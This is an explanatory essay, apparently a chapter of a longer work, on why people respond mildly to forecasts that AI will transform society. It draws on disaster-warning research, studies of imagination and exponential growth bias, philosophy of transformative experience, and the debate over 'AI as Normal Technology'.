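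An appeal to introspection is weak evidence, since a reader who remembers life before the internet may feel the change quite strongly. But the idea is precise enough to work through. Suppose that people compare the present with how things were *k* years ago, and that some quantity grows at a rate *g* each year. The change they notice is then

noticed change = (1 + *g*)ᵏ

and it stays the same however long the growth has lasted. Take a baseline of five years, purely for illustration. An economy that grows at 30% a year is about 700 times its original size after twenty-five years, but at any moment people would compare it with an economy 3.7 times smaller. They would feel the same jolt in the last year as in the fifth, and would never feel the seven-hundredfold change.

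By the same formula, an economy growing at 2% a year is only 1.1 times larger than it was five years earlier, so people with a shifting baseline would still notice a difference between slow and explosive growth, though a much smaller one than the totals suggest. A shifting baseline hides slow change better than fast change, and the forecasts are about fast change. The idea could explain why people would fail to notice a transformation within a decade only if their baseline shifted very quickly, perhaps within a year or so.

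People can also get used to warnings. In parts of the United States, tornado, flood and hurricane warnings are routine. The Office for Victims of Crime, an agency of the US Justice Department, says that residents there make plans, come to accept the warnings and gradually deny that a disaster is imminent. More pressing problems, such as money trouble, strengthen the denial. False alarms may add to it, though people who discount a source that has often been wrong are learning from experience.

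AI has its own history of achievements that stopped seeming remarkable. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people saw it as a landmark. Chess programs that could beat any human now run on ordinary phones, and players use them to practise. Something similar has happened with conversation. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in a written exchange, and millions of people now chat to software about everyday matters such as recipes and refunds.

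A shifting baseline would produce this pattern, but so would learning. Before 1997, someone could reasonably have thought that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it that year, though it could only play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of imminent upheaval had corrected a mistake. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people over several years what they expect an achievement to lead to, and see whether they lose interest even when those consequences arrive.

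### A warning without a place, a time or an action

Most writers who extend normalcy bias beyond sudden disasters rely on argument. The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, has an entry called *Normalcy bias* that defines it as refusing to plan for a disaster that has never happened before. In its main example, people feel safe building on flood plains once engineers have stopped the regular small floods, and they are exposed when a large one comes. The entry comes from a list of biases in judging the risk of human extinction. A LessWrong post, also called *Normalcy bias*, recommends the term as useful to quote in the forum's discussions.

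The flood plain illustrates how a history of small hazards could mislead people about a large one. Someone who has lived through personal computers, the internet and smartphones has seen ordinary life continue after each arrived with grand predictions. They may take the largest of these changes as the upper limit for what AI could do. But the example doesn't show that people reason this way about AI, and neither forum entry measured whether they do.

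The measurements come from situations that differ from AI in ways that complicate the comparison. A flood warning usually specifies which valley will flood, roughly when the water will arrive and where people should go. A forecast of transformative AI applies everywhere, and the date may be very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's range for superintelligence is one to ten years, which is too wide for an evacuation order. Most such forecasts also include no instructions for ordinary people.

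The lack of an instruction may matter most. Quarantelli argued that a warning has to tell people both that there is danger and what to do about it, and that people may fail to leave because nobody clearly told them to. On his account, someone who hears that AI will remake the economy and then goes to work as usual is not necessarily in denial, because they have been told about a danger but not what to do. Persuasion researchers call the missing part efficacy, the belief that an available action would work and that one can take it.

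Quarantelli also limited his conclusions to warnings of sudden emergencies. He set aside slow disasters such as famines, droughts and most epidemics, along with long-range earthquake predictions, because people are less likely to recognise, believe or respond to long-run warnings. An AI forecast resembles the cases he excluded. His work therefore suggests that people will respond weakly to such a forecast, but we can't use his detailed findings about floods and towers to estimate how weakly.

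The checking stage probably applies best to forecasts about AI. A person who hears an alarming one can do what the Denver families did and look at how others are reacting. They will find that their friends are still paying into pensions and their employer is still hiring trainees. A news programme that reports the forecast will then move on to sport, as the radio station returned to its usual schedule. The person will also find that experts disagree. Quarantelli found that people who encounter doubt while checking a warning may look for more information, but more often conclude that the warning was wrong or did not concern them.

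In a flood, this process usually ends because the water either comes or it doesn't. With AI, the signs that people can check remain ambiguous for years. A new chatbot may be an early sign of an industrial revolution or only an improvement on earlier chatbots, and people can't tell which by looking around the office. They could keep checking sensibly and never act.

Normalcy bias only partly explains why people underestimate the size of a coming change. The Denver researchers asked evacuated families how they had responded to warnings, and the New York investigators looked for what made some people start leaving later than others. Nobody varied the depth of the predicted flood to see whether families prepared differently for one metre of water and for ten. The evidence from disasters fits people who dismiss an AI forecast as hype fairly well, but it is less help in explaining those who believe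 the forecast and still expect a change about as large as the arrival of smartphones.

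## The view that the mind builds the future out of the familiar

Someone who believes that AI will transform society has never seen such a society, so they have to imagine it from what they know, which is mostly life today. On this view, what they imagine understates the change. They picture their own street and workplace with a clever machine added, and a mild reaction is about right for that picture.

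If the mind builds the future out of the familiar, people can fully believe a forecast and have normal feelings about it, yet still understand it only as "a big change". The argument for this view draws on how people imagine future events and how they extend trends.

### Memories as building material

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory of particular events in one's own life, such as a cousin's wedding, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge, such as the fact that weddings have guests. Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed in 2007 that people use episodic memory to imagine the future as well as to recall the past. To picture next summer's holiday, someone might take a beach from one memory, a friend from another and a meal from a third, and combine them into a scene that never happened.

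*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* explains that, according to the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, people rebuild a memory from its details each time they recall it. Because the details are so easy to separate, people can also recombine them into new events.

Much of the evidence comes from brain scans. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (McLelland, Schacter and Addis, 2022) cites several studies in which remembering the past and imagining the future activated the same network of brain regions. This overlap is ambiguous, because a person asked to imagine a future picnic could simply recall an old one. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how people think about time, describes an experiment that prevented this by having participants combine details from their own experiences into new events. The researchers found two distinct subsystems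 within the shared network, so imagining seems to involve more than remembering.

Szpunar, Chan and McDermott (2009), in *Contextual processing in episodic future thought*, studied the settings of imagined events. They scanned the brains of people who were remembering events, imagining future events in familiar places, or imagining future events in unfamiliar places. Three regions towards the back of the brain were as active for imagined events as for remembered ones when the place was familiar, but less active when it was unfamiliar. The researchers took this as evidence that people tend to set the future in places they remember.

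*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* points out that the hypothesis that people imagine the future by recombining memories doesn't explain why people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a region central to memory, also have great trouble finding their way around. People also use more than their own memories to imagine the future. Wang, Yue and Huang (2016), in *Episodic and Semantic Memory Contribute to Familiar and Novel Episodic Future Thinking*, found that people drew more on personal memories when they imagined familiar kinds of event and more on general knowledge when the event was novel. Someone trying to imagine a society remade by AI would probably rely on general knowledge, including what they have picked up from films.

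A larger problem with using this research to explain muted reactions to AI is that people can combine familiar parts into something unfamiliar. A dragon, for example, combines features of lizards and bats with fire, but it is clearly not an ordinary animal. If people can recombine what they know so freely, we still need to explain why they would imagine a future close to the present.

### Animals from another planet

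The psychologist Thomas Ward found a possible reason in experiments he published in 1994, in which people imagined a distant planet and drew a creature that lived there. Most of the creatures had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when Ward told people to use their wildest imagination. In 1997 he and Cynthia Sifonis asked for creatures wildly different from those on Earth and got much the same result. Ward called this pattern structured imagination.

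Ward and other colleagues later studied what people base their imagined creatures on. They asked 30 students to list the first 20 animals that came to mind, and 28 of them listed a cat. Another 71 students drew an alien animal and then wrote down what had influenced them. Of these, 45 mentioned particular animals from Earth, which tended to be the ones the first group had listed most often. Science fiction and similar influences came up in only 19% of the statements. Ward argues that people follow a path of least resistance, altering the first example that occurs to them because starting from nothing is hard work.

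People could combine what they remember in much stranger ways, but they settle for a small change to whatever comes to mind first. In *Creative Cognition*, Birdsell gave people a similar task and also found that they relied on structured imagination.

The instructions may partly explain why the drawings in Ward's experiment looked so familiar. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that experiments of this kind prompt people with familiar categories. Someone asked to draw an animal could reasonably think a glowing cloud would be the wrong answer. It's also unclear whether the drawings were mistaken. Eyes have evolved many times on Earth, and two matching sides are useful to an animal that moves forwards, so a biologist might guess much the same. Ward showed how people invent things, but nobody can check the drawings against real alien animals.

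People who imagine the future by starting from the present and changing one thing will usually be close, because most of next year will resemble this year. The habit fails only when many things change together, as forecasts of transformative AI describe.

### Today's life with one new device

The easiest way to picture an AI that can do everything a family doctor does is to imagine a patient in a surgery talking to a screen. This picture replaces the doctor but leaves everything else unchanged, including the waiting room, the morning the patient took off work and the taxes or insurance that pay for the visit. But an AI that could do the doctor's work could probably also do the patient's job, the receptionist's job and much of the work of designing new drugs. The same technology would also change why the patient was there, what they did for a living and who paid for the visit.

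To follow these changes through, a person has to revise several parts of the picture at once, then revise them again in light of each other. Imagining only the screen takes far less effort. French artists around 1900 did something similar in a series of picture cards about the year 2000. One card shows a teacher feeding books into a machine that sends their contents through wires into the heads of his pupils, who still sit at desks in a classroom of 1900.

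A few old pictures are weak evidence, and it is easy to pick the funny ones. But the card shows how this view could explain identical reactions to a forecast of modest change and a forecast of an industrial revolution, which diminishing response cannot. Both forecasts may lead the listener to picture the same screen. If the reaction comes from that picture, it will be the same for both, much as the shoppers in the bird study seem to have reacted to one oily bird whatever number they were given.

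It remains an inference. Ward's experiments used animals, tools and fruit, and a society is harder to draw or to score for originality.

### Curves that people flatten

People may also underestimate change because they misjudge how fast it builds up. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, so the amount added gets larger at every step. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate this growth. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who describe the bias as a tendency to "linearize" exponential curves, or treat them as straight lines.

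In 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the best-known experiments, in which they gave people the first values of a series and asked them to continue it by intuition. In one series, each year's value was about 2.7 times the last, and the correct value for the tenth year was about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

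The answers followed a pattern, which Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, set out as a formula. If a series really multiplies by *e*ᵇ at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by

*α* × *e*^(*βb*)

Here *α* is 1 or slightly more, and *β* is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account, typically below 0.2. If a quantity doubles at each step, a person with a *β* of 0.2 will continue it as though it grew by a factor of 2⁰·², or about 15% a step. In this model, people allow for compounding, but at a rate so low that the result looks almost straight. Giving people more points on the curve didn't help.

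Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that the 1975 study is seriously flawed and that researchers kept citing it without checking, so its percentages deserve some caution. The size of the error also depends on the task. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people did much better with shrinking series, and that about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the mathematically correct kind of answer.

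The bias had practical consequences in March 2020, when confirmed cases of COVID-19 in the United States were doubling every three days. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans online to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, underestimating the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, so the error was not only arithmetical. It may also have depended on whose account of the epidemic people had been following.

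Estimates of past cases also depend on how closely people followed the news. Lammers and colleagues controlled for this by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time, then asking for the number 15 days later. Cases doubled every three days, so the correct answer was 32 times the starting number. Some participants answered at once, while others first estimated the number at each three-day step. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from how they worked out the answer.

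How a graph is drawn also affects how well people predict exponential growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that 122 people tested during the pandemic still badly underestimated it on ordinary graphs. Their predictions were much better on logarithmic graphs, where each tenfold rise takes up the same height and steady exponential growth looks like a straight line.

This error can become large within a few years. Something that doubles every four months is 8 times its original size after one year and 2⁹, or 512, times after three. Someone who has watched the first year sees a gain of 7 times the original size and may expect the same gain each year, reaching 22 times after three years. Someone whose estimates follow the formula from the end of the first year, with a *β* of 0.2, expects about 18 times.

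| Time | Actual size | Straight line from the first year | Formula, with *β* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 years | 64 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 years | 512 | 22 | 18 |

The example illustrates the error and is not a forecast. Real growth often slows, and a cautious guess may then be more accurate than one that assumes continued doubling. Some of the Americans who gave low estimates for COVID-19 may have expected lockdowns to slow its spread.

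Exponential growth bias also makes slow and fast futures seem closer together than they are. Someone who projects growth in a straight line expects an economy growing at 2% a year to be 1.2 times its original size after ten years, which is almost exactly right. At 30% a year, they expect it to be 4 times its original size, when it would actually be 13.8 times. From the same starting size, the fast-growing economy would end up about eleven times as large as the slow-growing one, but they expect it to be little more than three times as large. They would still know which change was bigger.

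This obstacle is the easiest in this section to overcome because anyone can do so with a calculator, but they can't calculate what life in an economy 13.8 times larger would be like.

### People who expect to stay as they are

People who imagine the future usually picture themselves in it. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that people expect their future self to be much like their present one. They asked thousands of adults about their personality, values and tastes. Some said how much these had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten.

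"The End of History Illusion" compared people's predictions and memories of change over the same decade of life. For example, it compared the changes that 30-year-olds expected by age 40 with the changes that 40-year-olds remembered since age 30. Younger people consistently expected less change than older people reported, and even people in late middle age underestimated how much they would still change. The illusion is so named because people seem to treat the present as the moment when they finished becoming who they are.

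Critics object that the researchers compared people born at different times instead of following the same people for ten years, and that the 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues partly answered this by using a separate survey that had measured the same adults' personalities twice, years apart. They found about as much change in it as their own participants remembered. That supports the personality result, but the same might not be true of tastes and values.

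It is harder to dismiss the statistical objection that part of the illusion could come from the questionnaire. Suppose a woman rates her sociability at 4 out of 7 and thinks she is equally likely to be at 3 or at 5 in ten years. If she has to give one number for her future self, her best guess is 4. The researcher then records a predicted change of zero, although the woman expects to change and just doesn't know in which direction. The objection matters less where people say directly how much change they expect.

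If the effect is real, it bears on AI only indirectly, because it concerns a person's own character rather than society. Someone imagining a world where machines do most jobs probably imagines still wanting what they want now. A surgeon who takes pride in her work may think only of losing it, and a man who hates his job may think only of the free time. Either might want something different after ten years in that world.

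### Anders and Lifton on the bomb

Long before psychologists measured the limits of imagination, the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine. In the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth. His main example was the hydrogen bomb.

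Anders starts from the claim that human capacities have different limits. Technology has enormously expanded what people can make, and may go on doing so, but what they can imagine has grown much less, and what they can feel less still. In his example, people can kill thousands, picture perhaps ten of the dead, and mourn one at most. The gap between these capacities therefore widens with every increase in technical power, even if nobody becomes more callous or stupid. Because modern people can't imagine what they make, Anders later described them as the reverse of ordinary utopians, who imagine things they can't make.

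He also blamed faith in progress and the division of labour for what he called blindness to the apocalypse. Faith in progress led people to expect no bad ending, and the division of labour let each worker attend to a small task without asking what the whole was for. But he thought people had a duty to stretch their imagination deliberately until it came closer to matching what they could do.

Anders anticipated much of the research on scope insensitivity and added a reason to expect the problem to get worse. However, he offered no measurements, and his example of the dead does not separate imagining from feeling. The distinction matters for AI because a person may be unable to picture the changed society at all, and so never get as far as feeling too little about it. The bomb also already existed when Anders wrote, and photographs of Hiroshima showed what a smaller one had done. Anyone trying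 to stretch their imagination towards a society with transformative AI first has to choose among many disputed forecasts.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied the same subject by interviewing survivors in Hiroshima in 1962, and published *Death in Life* a few years later. Many told him that very soon after the explosion they stopped responding emotionally, even though they saw people dying around them and knew what was happening. Lifton called this "psychic closing-off", and used "psychic numbing" for the longer-lasting form. He thought it protected people from being overwhelmed at first, but could damage their lives if it persisted.

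Psychic numbing sounds like psychophysical numbing, in which each further death adds less feeling, but the mechanism is different. Lifton's survivors shut down emotionally because what they had seen was unbearable, not because they couldn't picture it.

Lifton later extended the idea of numbing to everyone who lived under the threat of nuclear war. But someone who has never seen a city burn may be calm simply because nothing vivid comes to mind. Numbing could fit people who have thought hard about an AI catastrophe and had to stop in order to get through the day. It fits less well with someone who hears about AI on the radio and thinks of a better phone, because that person has no frightening thought to shut out.

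### Experiences that people cannot judge in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that, for some experiences, people can't learn what they need to know by imagining them, however hard they try. This claim is stricter than Anders's view that people could stretch their imagination if they tried.

Paul describes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way, as with a new taste or seeing colour for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes their deepest preferences or their sense of who they are. Having a first child can do both. So could becoming a vampire, an example Paul uses because the vampires all recommend it, but only after a change that may have altered their preferences.

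Her target is a standard account of rational choice. On that account, a person lists the possible outcomes of an option, gives each one a probability *p* and a value *u*, and adds up the products:

expected value = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

The person then chooses the option with the highest total. Paul accepts that this works when the person can judge the values. But if the value of becoming a parent depends on what it is like to be one, a childless person can't fill in *u*. If parenthood would also change what they care about, they don't know whether to use their present preferences or their later ones. Paul suggests that people in this position should ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

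Other philosophers think people can still make the calculation. Richard Pettigrew argues that people can treat uncertainty about their own values like any other uncertainty. After talking to parents, someone might think there is a 70% chance they would value parenthood at 10 and a 30% chance they would value it at −5. They can then calculate an expected value of 5.5 without imagining what being a parent is like. Paul replies that statistics about other parents leave out the chooser's own point of view, which people rightly want to use in decisions about their own lives.

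Some of this also applies to changes in society. A farm worker in 1750 could not have known what it would be like to live in an industrial city, and would have wanted different things if they had grown up in one. Evidence is harder to get about a change in society than about parenthood, because a childless person can ask parents, but nobody has lived in an economy run mostly by AI. The closest experience is perhaps that of migrants who moved from villages to big cities.

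Paul's point about choice applies less well to AI. The parent in her example decides whether to have a child, but most people don't decide whether AI transforms society. Her puzzle would apply to a voter, a legislator or the head of an AI company, and they would be choosing for millions of others whose preferences might change in different ways. Children born after the change would have no earlier preferences to compare with the new ones.

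Many of the judgements people need to make about AI also don't depend on knowing what an outcome would feel like. People can know that mass unemployment without an income would be bad, or that a cure for cancer would be good, without having lived through either. Paul's argument doesn't apply to these judgements, because it concerns outcomes whose value depends on the experience itself.

Paul's argument gives people a reason to be unsure whether a change would be good or bad, but hardly any reason to think it would be small. People expecting their first child can't know what parenthood will be like, but they know it will change their lives more than a new sofa will, and they rearrange the house and their working hours months ahead. Similarly, a person could be in the position Paul describes with respect to AI and still tell a change the size of the internet from one the size of the industrial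 revolution.

### The same limits in experts

Specialists build the future from familiar parts too. Ward found structured imagination in science fiction authors as well as students. David Jansson and Steven Smith reported in 1991 that design engineers who had seen an example spill-proof cup carried its features into their own designs, even when they were told to avoid them. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that people with advanced mathematical training also underestimate exponential growth, and Lammers and colleagues cite similar findings for people with relevant experience of growth.

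Experts can use tools to get around some of these limits. An epidemiologist who would underestimate a curve's growth by eye can run a model, and an economist can put 30% into a spreadsheet. No comparable tool exists for picturing how people would live, so experts have less of an advantage there and also rely on examples. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by comparison with farming and industry, and the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed compare AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Those three technologies took decades to spread, which is evidence about how long AI might take. Someone who expects AI to be far bigger could still accuse the economists of following Ward's path of least resistance, but an economist who had weighed that evidence carefully could give the same answer as one who had used the first example that came to mind.

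## The view that ordinary people's reserve is reasonable

Someone who hears on the radio that AI will remake the economy within ten years, thinks "we'll see" and drives to work may have judged the matter well, though the explanations so far treat such a muted reaction as a fault in feeling, belief or imagination. Powerful technologies have usually taken decades to change ordinary life, and most predictions of imminent upheaval have failed. The listener also can't check this prediction and may have nothing to do differently if it is true. Some of these reasons for reserve are much stronger than others.

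### Normal in the way electricity was normal

The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The title misleads many people. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting a small change. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society through the same slow processes as earlier tools. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might outthink everyone.

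They separate what happens in a laboratory from what happens elsewhere. A new method, such as the large language model behind today's chatbots, is an invention, and a product that uses it is an innovation. Adoption happens when people and firms decide to use the product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the last stage, diffusion, as the changes in work processes, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage: language models, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps with it, and eventually extreme personalisation.

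Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply to the essay, quotes several of the essay's examples. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but that took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people. Hospitals also have reasons to be cautious. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

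If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, expecting the next few years to look much like the last few isn't a failure of imagination. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that when people ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025".

The guide also does not assume that AI research will stall. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. The guide describes this as strange, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. It says the same would hold if AI began to improve itself, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-20th-century equipment, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

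Their later statements leave more room for a break with the past. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He was not very worried about that, and he thought no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they were founding an organisation whose work would include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They still expect the pace of change to depend on people and organisations. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years.

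They have also said that the change could be large. In the 2026 talk, Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Some critics think "normal" is the wrong word for that. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the essay seems to describe systems that think almost as flexibly as people do. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk says that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". The essay supports reserve about how soon the change will come, but it doesn't give grounds for expecting a small change.

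### Two readings of the same year

The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most careful. It says doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to approve a sepsis tool, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In another study it cites, the use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project considers hours a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon despite its importance.

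Both sets of figures could be right. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI, but the hospital's staffing, billing and legal duties stay as they were, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect those to change slowly.

The AI Futures Project's argument is stronger for AI companies, which face little regulation and are skilled at using AI in their own research. The caution of hospitals would not slow down a loop in which AI improves AI. The dispute is then about what happens when the resulting system leaves the lab. Narayanan and Kapoor think a far more capable system would still have to wait for trials, permits and retraining, while the AI Futures Project thinks it could help its owners get through them faster. Past technologies offer little guidance because none of them could plan its own introduction.

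*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It argues that this does not make AI normal, because slow adoption reflects how institutions work, and a change that starts slowly can still be unlike any before it.

Both sides can cite events of 2026 in support of their views. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable, and he accepted the essay's account of the labour market. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to the software that AI now writes and to an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. It also claims that two of the essay's predictions have failed or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform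 trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. Fast progress in the lab and an ordinary-looking economy are compatible with both views for now, so the year's events give little reason to prefer either.

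Thompson still thought AI too dangerous for governments to treat as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), acknowledging that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational change. They want society to become more resilient to such attacks but say governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Slow diffusion is therefore a better reason for calm about jobs than about misuse.

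### A long record of failed predictions

Many people have heard plenty of predictions, even if they don't know what diffusion is. Mounk recalls that in 2017 a man who is now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed out of a window at a green field and told him that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes failed predictions on a larger scale. After the First World War, thinkers across the West feared that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Later generations feared the same of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, but civilisation has so far survived. The article adds that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from this record of failure.

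A poor record limits how far a new warning should move anyone. Suppose that 2% of predictions of imminent upheaval come true, and that experts issue a warning in 90% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 predictions, 20 are true and 980 are false. Experts warn about 18 of the true ones and 196 of the false ones, so only 18 of their 214 warnings are right:

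P(true | warning) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.084

The warning raises the probability from 2% to about 8%. A listener who takes the experts seriously enough to multiply the odds by four and a half should still think the prediction is probably wrong.

The answer depends heavily on some of these figures and hardly at all on others.

| Change to the example | Probability after the warning |
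|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Experts warn in every true case | 9% |
| Experts warn in only 5% of false cases | 27% |
| 10% of comparable predictions come true | 33% |
| 0.5% of comparable predictions come true | 2% |
| A second, fully independent group of experts also warns | 29% |

How much weight an expert warning deserves depends heavily on how often experts raise false alarms and on what share of comparable predictions come true, and very little on how often experts catch a real upheaval. The share that come true depends on which predictions count as comparable. If AI is grouped with predicted ends of civilisation, none has come true, but if it is grouped with steam power and electricity, several technologies did transform society, though slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* questions whether AI belongs with electricity, because earlier tools helped people think and act, while AI can do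 some of the thinking itself.

Scoring old predictions takes judgement too. Palladium credits some writers of the 1920s and 1930s with foreseeing the mass bombing of cities, even though they overestimated what it would achieve. The same fears led governments to sign the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships. A warning may fail to come true because people acted on it, and counting it as a false alarm understates the share of warnings that were sound.

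Independence is hard to judge from outside. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works there, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. An article in the magazine Prospect says that such warnings are years old, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and criticises journalists for hardly asking where the claims came from and assuming that the people who build the technology must know best.

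If researchers in a few companies have read the same books and talk mostly to one another, warnings from ten of them may count for little more than a warning from one. The second group in the table would then add almost nothing. But the researchers may also agree because they have seen the same good evidence, so a listener can't dismiss them just because they know each other.

GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (September 2026) gives another reason to discount insiders' warnings. AI companies preparing to sell shares benefit when people think their products are all-powerful. In the example, this means insiders warn in a larger share of the false cases. This incentive explains a chief executive's warning better than a resignation, though, since someone who has just left a company has less reason to advertise for it.

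### Tornadoes and the boy who cried wolf

Economists and sociologists have studied how false alarms affect people's response to real danger, mostly with weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different histories of false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, even after controlling for other differences. This is consistent with people taking warnings less seriously after false alarms, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to the warnings.

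Studies that asked people directly have had more mixed results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues also found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, but people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate did not match their county's record. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found the same mismatch among residents of the southeastern states, but the county's record did not predict whether people took shelter. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents whom officials had told to leave for a hurricane that then missed them. The false alarm had little influence on whether they left for the next one.

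So false alarms may weaken people's response, but the effect is neither certain nor automatic. These studies also cast doubt on the track-record argument as an explanation of people's behavior. Residents of tornado-prone areas hear many warnings from one official source and soon learn whether a tornado came, yet they have a poor idea of how often the warnings are wrong. People seem unlikely to keep better track of predictions about technology, which come from hundreds of sources over decades. They may be as calm as the record of past predictions justifies, but for other reasons.

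### When it isn't worth finding out

Most people won't study a doubtful forecast, for a reason the economist Anthony Downs gave in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Gathering information takes time and effort, and a single voter almost never changes the outcome of an election, so a sensible voter learns little about politics. Economists call this rational ignorance.

In its simplest form, learning is worth the trouble only if

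*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that what a person learns will change the outcome, *B* is how much they would gain from a better outcome, and *C* is the cost of learning. Suppose a woman would be $50,000 better off under the right AI policy, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter. Studying the question is then worth half a cent to her. She would do better to spend the evening with her children.

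If ordinary people's reserve is reasonable, the best explanation for why they hear only "a big change" is that none of their decisions depend on its size. They therefore have no reason to work out how large it would be, just as few people learn how far away a star is. Doubt about the forecast doesn't explain this, because it concerns how likely the change is, not its size.

The rational ignorance argument is weaker for private decisions. The same woman decides on her own whether to retrain and which degree to help her son pay for. An evening's reading with a 5% chance of improving one of those decisions by $10,000 would be worth $500. It is rational for her not to study AI policy, but if AI might soon change her trade, ignoring that is rational only if she thinks reading about it would be useless.

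An ordinary person's reserve may be reasonable, because a strong case for a conclusion she can't check may give her little reason to believe it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended this attitude in an essay called *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading eccentric theories of ancient history that convinced him, then rebuttals that also convinced him, then replies to the rebuttals that persuaded him again. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field he didn't know, so the feeling of being convinced was worthless as evidence. He thinks most people are right to ignore such clever arguments and keep their previous opinion.

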